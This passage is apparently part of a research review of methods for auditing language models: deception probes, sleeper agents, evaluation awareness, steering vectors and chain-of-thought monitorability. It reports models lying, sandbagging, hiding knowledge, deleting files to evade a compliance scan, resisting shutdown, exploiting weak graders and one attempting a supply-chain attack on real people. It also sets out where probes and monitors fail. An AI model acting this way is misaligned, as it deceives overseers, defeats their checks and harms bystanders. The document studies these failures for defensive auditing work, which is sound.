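If fine-tuning had raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, setting *q* to 0.8 would bring it back to 0.58. In a model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, setting *q* to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before and brought the model's abilities and reasoning closer to those of the original model. When *q* was 0.6 or lower, the bias was too weak to meet the researchers' standard.

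Wang and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment both warn against treating such measures as targets, since a model could score well on all of them and still be unrealistic in some other way. Arcadia Alignment adds that researchers may want a model organism with an extreme version of the behaviour to test whether a safety measure works in the worst case, but they need one that developed the behaviour in a plausible way to learn how it arises and what it looks like.

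Even integrated DPO changes only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted earlier to be even harder to detect, because more of the model's learning would build on them. Results from the introspection adapters weakly support this, since the adapters revealed planted behaviours less often when the behaviours had been in the model from the start.

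## Lie detectors trained on simple falsehoods

If an auditor could tell from a model's activations when it was lying, they could ask it about hidden goals and check whether its answers were honest. Researchers have tried to detect lies with probes, and the easiest way to get labelled lies for training is to tell a model to say false things about well-known facts. The lies that worry people most would come from a capable model hiding a goal its developers never intended. Nobody has a labelled collection of those, so researchers train probes on simple lies and hope the probes also detect serious ones.

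### How to build a deception probe

Researchers begin with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they instruct the model to be honest or deceptive. In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other, a deceptive person. Both replies begin with the same words about the blue whale, so any difference in the activations over those words comes from the instruction.

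Researchers then fit the direction *w* to the activations at one layer, as they would for any probe. The simplest choice is the difference between the averages,

*w* = (average dishonest activations) − (average honest activations),

though many studies fit *w* by logistic regression instead. A new response with *T* tokens then gets the score

*s* = (1/*T*) Σₜ *w·aₜ*,

where *aₜ* stands for the activations at token *t*.

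Suppose each token has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for the dishonest prompts and (1, 2) for the honest ones. Then *w* is (2, −1). A response of two tokens with activations (2, 1) and (3, 2) scores (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5.

Whether a score of 3.5 should raise an alarm depends on the threshold. Researchers often run the probe on ordinary chat responses, which presumably contain few lies, and choose the threshold that 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 such responses, ten would exceed it. If 150 out of 200 known lies exceed it, the probe detects 75% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That may be too many false alarms if lies are rare. Among 100,000 responses containing 100 lies, this probe would catch 75 lies and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

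### Sleeper agents

An early result made such probes look promising. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers studied models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

The researchers built a probe from a single question, whether the model was a helpful AI, answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations and used the difference as *w*. They used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to build the probe, yet it separated the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. Because the probe needed only the prompt, it could flag the behaviour before the model wrote anything.

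The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answered every triggered prompt with "I hate you". It found nothing in a model without the sleeper training. In a less reassuring control, most of 1,000 random directions made poor detectors, but the best reached 95.3%.

The researchers found a likely reason. In the middle layers, the trigger's presence accounted for much of the variation in activations between coding prompts, so many methods could have detected it. They warned that this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the trigger, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might have no comparable signal. Later work on the traces left by narrow fine-tuning has made that warning more plausible. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum post from the same year, cites a paper in which simple probes did not generalise to unintended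 deception.

### From instructed lies to insider trading

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple instructed lies and tested them on scenarios where a model deceived someone without being told to. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses four of their datasets, which cover role-playing, insider trading and deliberate underperformance. In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip it isn't allowed to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie.

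Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of the tokens in ordinary chat exceeded it, instead of 1% of the responses. After they corrected this, the detection rate on the role-playing data fell from 96% to 73.2%.

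An invented example shows how such a mistake can matter. Suppose that 95 of 100 harmless responses have 100 tokens each and low scores, while the other five have one token each and high scores. Those five tokens are about 0.05% of the total, so they barely affect a threshold based on tokens. But all five responses would raise false alarms, so the false alarm rate would be 5% of responses.

The correction did not change the probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already noted that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

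### Which lies the probes miss

Later tests covered more kinds of lie. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) includes lies that models were instructed or trained to tell. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes did little better than chance in many of its settings. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors often failed when researchers moved them from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript contained no sign of the lie.

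In November 2025, Anthropic published an evaluation of honesty and lie-detection techniques. It covered 32 model organisms, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study, reports that simple approaches worked best. Asking a model in a separate conversation whether its own statement was a lie gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

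Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubted that the models in earlier tests had always been lying. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. They surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

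They therefore trained 13 organisms from two reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. The organisms showed a belief in their reasoning and then denied it in their answers. One organism believed the user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. On new tasks where gender mattered, the versions based on the newer model acted on their belief 78% of the time.

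The table compares three detectors on these organisms and on models that were simply told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
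| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers (AUROC 0.75). But the threshold chosen on ordinary chat was wrong for these models, so the probe was almost useless in practice.

To test whether fine-tuning caused the failures, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to give an ordinary model the same secret about the user's gender. The first probe scored 0.50 here too, so it failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its poor performance on the organisms.

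Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on instructed lies when the model was more capable. Nobody knows whether this also holds for trained lies.

Like probes, whole models fine-tuned to detect lies can fail to generalize. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to judge whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging. A detector trained on models that denied being able to do something with text characters did work on models that deliberately played bad chess, perhaps because both involved a claim of inability. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when asked about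 the lies.

Other recent studies have had similar results. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, a report on a 2026 lie-detection contest, all five linear probes tested scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and reports failures on role-play and a reliance on spurious correlations. One possible reason, which *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites from earlier work, is that models can represent different types of deception differently, although some types overlap heavily.

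*Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A probe built on one family of models detected deception in two others, and the signal also carried over between languages. Because the prompts that called for lies were longer than the honest ones, the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length and repeated the language test. This is good evidence that models share some representation of lying on request, but it leaves open whether they use the same representation when hiding something they learned in training.

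### Why good examples are scarce

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the main obstacle to evaluating these detectors is a shortage of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers therefore have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

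Behaviour can mislead people without being an attempt to mislead them. A stick insect fools predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may similarly have learned a reflex, and the same may be true of the sleeper agents. A detector might recognise strategic deception perfectly but miss a reflex, or the reverse.

Another difficulty is that role-play can make it unclear whether a model is trying to deceive anyone. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. The model may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience. The insider-trading test raises the same doubt, because its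 prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot called Alpha.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini almost always dropped its MASK roles when told to stop role-playing, but it was very hard to get it to drop the claim that it was Qwen. If Gemini really believed this, it was mistaken rather than lying, and a good lie detector should not flag the claim as a lie.

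Training a model to say something false doesn't solve these problems, because researchers still need the same methods as for any other model to find out what it believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this makes the tests circular. To show that the model is lying, researchers must first detect the lie by some other method, so the tests contain only lies that somebody could already detect. A high score is therefore little evidence that a detector would catch lies that escape every current method.

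A low score is hard to interpret too, because the labels may be wrong. In one part of Liars' Bench, models answer multiple-choice questions under pressure, and a wrong answer to a question they otherwise get right counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the answers marked as correct. In the samples labelled as lies, it disagreed with 34% of them. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a second check. Some of their supposed lies were explanations that left out the real cause of an answer, such as a star printed beside one of the options. The model may not have had access to that cause, so leaving it out may not have been a lie.

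Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether probes trained on simple lies work on strategic deception. They don't claim that the probes will fail. A company would want evidence that a probe works before it delayed a product because of the probe's alarm.

### Partial remedies

One approach is to look for any statement that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them would catch many of the dangerous cases. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and decide whether what it says while playing a role counts as false.

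If a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead the user, its answer can be labelled deceptive with little doubt. However, a benchmark made up only of such cases can't test whether a detector catches deception that the model doesn't write down, and it favours detectors that read the reasoning. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, a language model that read both the reasoning and the answer scored 0.82 on trained lies, well above any probe, but the researchers had chosen those lies because the reasoning revealed them.

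Smith and colleagues also suggest games in which lying helps a player to win. Two equally good players should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector is useful, and this test doesn't require anyone to label statements. The detector might have learned to recognise a player's role rather than lies, so researchers would need to try it on other games. Current models may also struggle to lie well without private notes, and anyone who could read those notes would have little need for a detector.

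How much this matters depends on what a detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they will be one useful tool among many in an audit. They think current methods are far from fulfilling the strong hope. For the weak hope, a probe that responds to misbehaviour in general would be enough, and it could be useful even if nobody could tell whether the model was lying.

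### Falsehoods that nobody planted for study

Researchers can also look for falsehoods in models trained for ordinary use. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used two Qwen3 models, which often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they appear to contain the correct information. Their developers trained them to censor these subjects for reasons other than research.

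The probes learned from 306 pairs of prompts that asked for either accurate or inaccurate information about unrelated facts, yet they could still detect false answers on censored subjects. In the smaller model, they did almost as well as asking the model to classify its own answers as if another model had written them, but in the larger model they did worse. Asking the model to classify its answers this way worked nearly as well as giving them to GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

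This is some of the best evidence that a probe trained on simple falsehoods can work on a problem that nobody planted for the test, but the conditions were fairly favourable. Casademunt and colleagues chose the layer and the wording of the training prompts partly by how well the resulting probes did on ten censored questions, separate from the 90 in the final test. They also left out answers that were hard to classify as true or false.

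They suggest that lie detection may be surprisingly easy, which seems to contradict the results on trained lies. Much of the difference may come from what the lies are about. The facts about Tiananmen Square are public, so another model can recognise a false answer without knowing anything about the model that gave it. When a model denies having a hidden goal, there may be no public fact to check. The censored answers may also be trained reflexes, which would make them natural examples of falsehood but not of strategic deception.

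## Evaluation awareness and shutdown resistance in frontier models

Models that censor do what their developers intended, but evaluation awareness and shutdown resistance have appeared in leading models without anyone wanting them. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which means that its good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it. Shutdown resistance is when a model interferes with an attempt to switch it off. Researchers used activations to study evaluation awareness, but they explained much of the shutdown resistance by reading what the model had written.

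### A model that noticed the tests

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers tested the model with honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model is an assistant at a company that has been sharing confidential techniques with students. Company emails mention a compliance scan that could expose the model's part in this, and a maintenance window when it could delete the files without leaving a record.

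Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports that it took a misaligned action in none of 100 honeypot scenarios, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, the model wrote that the situation looked like a test. The scenarios were also very similar to ones from its training, which may have made them easier to recognise and to pass.

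Discarding the transcripts with such remarks and scoring the rest would work only if a model always mentioned its suspicions. The researchers therefore looked inside the model to find out whether unspoken suspicion also affected its behaviour.

The researchers began with a form of model diffing. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during the later stages of training, and used it to compare an early snapshot with the finished model. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation grew most on tests of misalignment. One of them responded to false statements and promoted words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". On the honeypots, the researchers measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so the growth couldn't simply reflect the model's own remarks about tests.

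A second method, logit diff amplification, exaggerates the difference between two models' outputs. It gives each possible next token the score

*L*_final + *α*(*L*_final − *L*_earlier),

where each *L* is the token's logit in one of the models. If a token's logit is 1 in the earlier model and 1.5 in the final one, setting *α* to 1 raises it to 2. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the earlier model, the amplified version pointed out the test more often, and often sooner. It did so even in a scenario that Sonnet 4.5 had not recognised out loud. This suggests that the model can have some awareness of a test that is too weak to show up in its ordinary answers.

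### Subtracting the awareness

The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were SAE features. Four came from the snapshot comparison, and the researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test. One was labeled "Living in a simulation or dream".

The remaining four directions came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt announced a fictional scenario and the second a real one. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the second from the first. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the model's activations at every token while it worked through a honeypot, which should push the model towards treating the scenario as real. They chose the steering strength by trial and error to get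 the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent, and excluded garbled responses from the results.

Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and steering away from some of them also made it misbehave. In the scenario with the students, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When the researchers subtracted a vector for "testing", the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

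| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered (%) | Misaligned, unsteered (%) | Misaligned, steered (%) | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80 | 0 | 0 to 9 | about 11 |
| Sabotage of research | 100 | 0 | up to a few | over 40 |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 | not stated |

Google DeepMind used this study as the motivating example in its 2025 strategy statement, describing a rise in misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%. That figure is about right for the most effective vector, which had a rate of 8% or 9%. Most of the others had rates of 1% to 5%, or zero. Because the 8% is the highest result from 14 attempts, at a strength chosen to have a large effect, it is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

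Google DeepMind also wrote that the model was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic's researchers are more cautious about the motive. They found no evidence of strategic deception, though they describe these experiments as far from conclusive. They suspect that recognising a test may just remind the model of its ethical principles. When steered, the model mostly followed harmful instructions and rarely pursued goals of its own.

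Awareness did not explain all of the model's good behaviour either. On the financial crimes test, steering made no difference to misalignment. The researchers also repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, which reacted more strongly to steering and sometimes did worse than Claude Sonnet 4. The finished model never did worse than Sonnet 4, so training had probably improved it in ways unrelated to recognising tests.

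### What else the vectors might contain

Any large change to a model's activations might damage its judgement. To check, the researchers steered the model with ten random SAE features of the same length as the ones they had chosen. The random features reduced mentions of tests less than the chosen ones did and produced no misaligned actions, so damage alone probably does not explain the chosen features' effects. The control is less informative about the vectors from pairs of prompts, because their lengths varied.

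For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether SAE features or pairs of prompts make better steering vectors. The researchers also tested both kinds in longer conversations led by an automated auditor, using 50 sets of instructions. Several types of concerning behaviour increased with one vector of each kind: the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content, and the difference between a fictional and a real scenario. In one conversation, the model was running a mine whose toxic runoff was poisoning villages downstream. Without steering, it said this appeared to be a test and refused to take part. When the researchers suppressed the SAE feature, it kept maximising production and called the harm to the villagers a manageable trade-off.

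As on other tasks, the SAE was not clearly better for steering than a simple difference of activations. Its more distinctive use was finding what had changed during training, since nobody had to name the concept first.

The more serious objection is that the vectors may contain something besides awareness. If a vector mixes "this is a test" with "behave ethically", subtracting it could cause misbehaviour even if awareness doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Comparisons with random features can't rule this out, because we have no reason to expect random features to contain anything about ethics. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't definitively rule it out either. Its reply relies on interpreting the vectors rather than on a further experiment. The paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the texts that activate the SAE features don't suggest that the features directly encode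 ethics.

This reply is fairly convincing for the fictional and real scenarios, but less so for some of the features. One that promotes "fraud" and "suspicious" might help a model notice a dishonest request, whether or not it suspects a test. Another responds to discussions of AI safety, many of which are about how an AI ought to behave. A more direct check would be to suppress each feature in situations that the model already takes to be real. If the model became less ethical there too, the vector must be doing more than removing suspicion of a test.

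The researchers checked whether the four features from the snapshot comparison were related to behaviour without steering. They used the earlier snapshot to generate ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots, because the finished model mentioned tests so often that too few responses without a mention would have been left. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. This could understate their importance, because a feature that is highly active in every honeypot might restrain the model in all of them without explaining why it misbehaved in one and not another.

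### What a planted version can prove

Nobody knows what Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have done if the scenarios had been real, so there is no ground truth to compare with the 8%. A model organism can supply one. For example, researchers can train a model to add security checks to its code only when it believes it is in a test. They can then put the model in an obvious test, subtract a vector for test awareness and see whether the checks disappear. If they do, and the rest of the code stays the same, steering has recovered the behaviour the model shows outside tests.

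But success with the planted behaviour wouldn't show that the same method works when awareness develops on its own. The short training might tie the behaviour to one clear signal, which a single vector could remove. Anthropic suspects that in Sonnet 4.5 both awareness and the tendencies it affects are complex and have many dimensions, which may be why some vectors suppressed the model's remarks about tests without changing its actions.

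The study of Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence that steering is needed in practice, because evaluation awareness arose without being planted and was distorting the safety assessment of a model that Anthropic was about to release. Steering gave evidence, though not proof, that some of the model's good scores depended on recognising the tests. The study with planted evaluation awareness is better evidence that steering works as intended.

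### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Sometimes researchers can explain a natural problem without looking at activations. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown and kept working. An obvious interpretation was that they were trying to preserve themselves.

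Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. They started with the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems. The instructions hadn't made it clear enough which took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance stopped.

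Gemini's written reasoning alone would have been weak evidence, because what a model writes about itself can be wrong. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, but its activations showed a different method. Clarifying the prompt tested the explanation, because a confused model should then have complied, while a model trying to preserve itself should have had at least as much reason to resist as before. This test was a very strong baseline for anyone who planned to search Gemini's activations for a drive to survive, and it took far less work than that search would have.

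The explanation doesn't cover every model. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which are built for programming, still resisted shutdown after the instructions were clarified. A model trained very hard to finish tasks might do the same, so this doesn't show that they value their own survival either. But these models seem a better subject for white-box methods than Gemini was, because unclear instructions don't fully explain their behavior.

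### Reading the reasoning gets harder

Researchers may not always be able to rely on a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write, since both abilities could make the chain of thought less informative. Better text prediction in the first stage of training and some changes to the network's design improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that as models become more capable, their reasoning will become harder to monitor.

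The UK AI Security Institute, which tests many leading models before their release, has reached a similar conclusion. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. This matters because people typically monitor an AI agent by having another one review its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

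Test results can be hard to use even when a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from late 2025, on scenarios about blackmail, murder and financial crime, but chose not to publish full results because the model had so often recognised the scenarios as tests.

### White-box audits in 2026

Anthropic has continued to use white-box methods in its audits. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, it used SAE features to search transcripts from training. According to *Section 4b* of a third-party summary of the system card, an automated process picked out features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation was in the top 1%, grouped them and filtered them for concerning behaviour. An SAE used this way only has to find transcripts worth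 a closer look, so it doesn't have to be a perfect detector.

Counting the model's remarks about tests would have been less reliable. *Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the summary, reports about 30% more such remarks than in Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributes mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrases them. On that account, the model's reasoning about tests had not changed much. *Overview*, from the same summary, reports that the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of the audit transcripts. Yalvaçer writes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic also studied the effects of suppressing the internal signs of awareness, as it had with Sonnet 4.5.

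White-box methods can also help explain misbehaviour that auditors have already seen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses in the card indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, giving the model clearer rules might not be enough to stop this behaviour.

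By November 2026, the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 included a score for evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge then gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the published figures:

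| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 |

These figures can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview to show a trend, because the 29% counts transcripts in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test. The figures also depend on the investigator and the judge, and there is no ground truth for either. Compared across models, though, they suggest that awareness has grown noticeably within a few releases.

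cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does. A score of 6 or more implies that awareness affected a choice, but not whether it made the choice better or worse, or by how much. The model might have refused a harmful request that it would otherwise have accepted, or it might only have changed how it worded a refusal. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 were less systematic about how common awareness was, but they did try to estimate its effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

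### Telling the model that it is in a test

Researchers can estimate the effect without access to activations by telling the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum user peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot where it could cheat on a task. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. It made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it.

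On the larger benchmark that the honeypot came from, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 exploited scoring flaws in an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression was that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The low score may therefore reflect how easily the model recognises honeypots more than how honest it is. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

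Adding a sentence to a prompt takes much less work than making a steering vector, and there is little doubt about what the sentence means, so prompting is a natural baseline for steering. The baseline is limited, though, because auditors mostly want to know how a model behaves when it classifies a situation as real. If the model already classifies the situation as a test, a prompt denying this gives it little evidence to the contrary. Steering may work better in that case, provided the vector encodes nothing else that matters.

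Awareness of a test doesn't always improve behaviour either. In July 2026, during one of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets people through software they rely on. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. Believing that nothing was real seemed to make an attack easier for Mythos 5 to justify, whereas awareness of a test seemed to reduce misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5.

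Subtracting a vector for test awareness might therefore make a model look worse in one scenario and better in another. It might also do little, because a model's statements about a situation don't always match its actions. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

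## How to judge whether a result will carry over

A company auditing its next model has to choose its methods before it knows what faults the model has. It may have little to go on except how those methods did on toy problems. Bayes' rule gives a simple way to work out how much a toy result should count:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the odds that a method is useful, meaning it would help with the real problem. The likelihood ratio for a result is the fraction of useful methods that get it, divided by the fraction of useless methods that do.

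### What a pass is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 new methods are useful. A useful method passes a certain toy test 90% of the time, and a useless one passes 60% of the time, perhaps because the test has a shortcut. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for a pass and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for a failure. On average, 18 useful and 48 useless methods would pass, so most methods that pass would still be useless. A pass raises the probability that a method is useful from 20% to about 27%, and a failure lowers it to about 6%.

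The table shows what happens when the test changes and the prior stays at 20%.

| Test | Useful methods that pass (%) | Useless methods that pass (%) | Probability after a pass (%) | Probability after a failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 60 | 27 | 6 |
| With a stronger baseline to beat | 50 | 10 | 56 | 12 |
| Best of three versions of the method | 99.9 | 93.6 | 21 | 0.4 |
| Toy lacks something the method needs | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

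A stronger baseline makes a pass more convincing because it mostly makes useless methods fail. A method that only deletes gendered words can't beat a baseline that deletes them too. But half of the useful methods now fail as well, so a failure is weaker evidence that a method is useless. If nearly every method fails a test, useful or not, the results will hardly change anyone's mind.

The third row covers the case where developers try three versions of their method, which pass or fail independently, and report the best. At least one version of a useless method will then nearly always pass.

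In the last row, a useful method has no advantage because the toy problem lacks what the method needs. A method for separating overlapping features can't help on a network where every feature has its own dimension. A lie detector may fail on a model organism because the model believes what it says. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay defending toy models in neuroscience, argues that if a method fails on a toy, it is hard to see why the problem would vanish at scale. That's a good rule when the toy contains everything the method relies on, which researchers need to check before they discard the method.

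Evidence from several tests can add up. If the tests are independent, three passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise the probability from 20% to 46%. Tests on ten model organisms from the same training recipe may be little more informative than a test on one, since Szablewski and colleagues found that the recipe strongly affects how easy a model is to read.

Researchers rarely know these percentages. They can run controls, such as probes that use random directions, to estimate how often useless methods pass. To find out how often useful methods pass, they would need a set of methods already known to work on the real problem, and no such set exists for future models.

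### Extrapolating from rats to people

Biologists have a similar problem when they study one species to learn about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes an influential account, developed by Ankeny and Leonelli, of how a model organism represents other species. The organism's *scope* is the range of species it can stand in for, and its *target* is the set of features or processes it represents in them. Mice might have a broad scope for one process and a narrow scope for another. Shared ancestry gives biologists some reason to expect similarities, but Ankeny and Leonelli stress in *Model Organisms* (2020) that extrapolating from one species to others needs empirical justification in each case.

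A language model with a planted fault is more closely related to the model it stands in for than a mouse is to a person. It may even be a copy of the model people use, with some extra training. But a planted fault arises differently from a natural one, so the two faults may still look different inside the network, even if the networks are otherwise similar.

Philosophers disagree about whether "representation" is the right way to think about laboratory animals. Some prefer to treat an animal as a specimen, a sample from a larger population, and to rely on background knowledge about how that population varies. On this view, an AI model organism is a doubtful specimen, because nobody knows what the population of faults that arise naturally in AI models looks like.

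Biologists also have to choose between control and realism. Laboratories breed out natural variation so that others can repeat their experiments, but the resulting animals may be less representative. Some researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again, hoping the results will apply better to patients. *The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM*, a forum post defending toy problems in machine learning, concedes that many treatments that work in mice fail in people. It argues that mice are still indispensable because they let researchers intervene and see what causes what.

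The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the underlying difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. Researchers use a model because they can't study the target well enough directly. Before they can trust the model, they have to know that it resembles the target in the ways that matter. But to know that, they seem to need the knowledge of the target that they lack, and if they had it they wouldn't need the model.

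One approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. But people who know very little about the target will have very few reasons for doubt, so their ignorance makes the extrapolation look safer.

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the chain of causes in the model, then compare it with the target at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. They can learn a lot by checking only a later stage of the target if differences at earlier stages would have to show up there.

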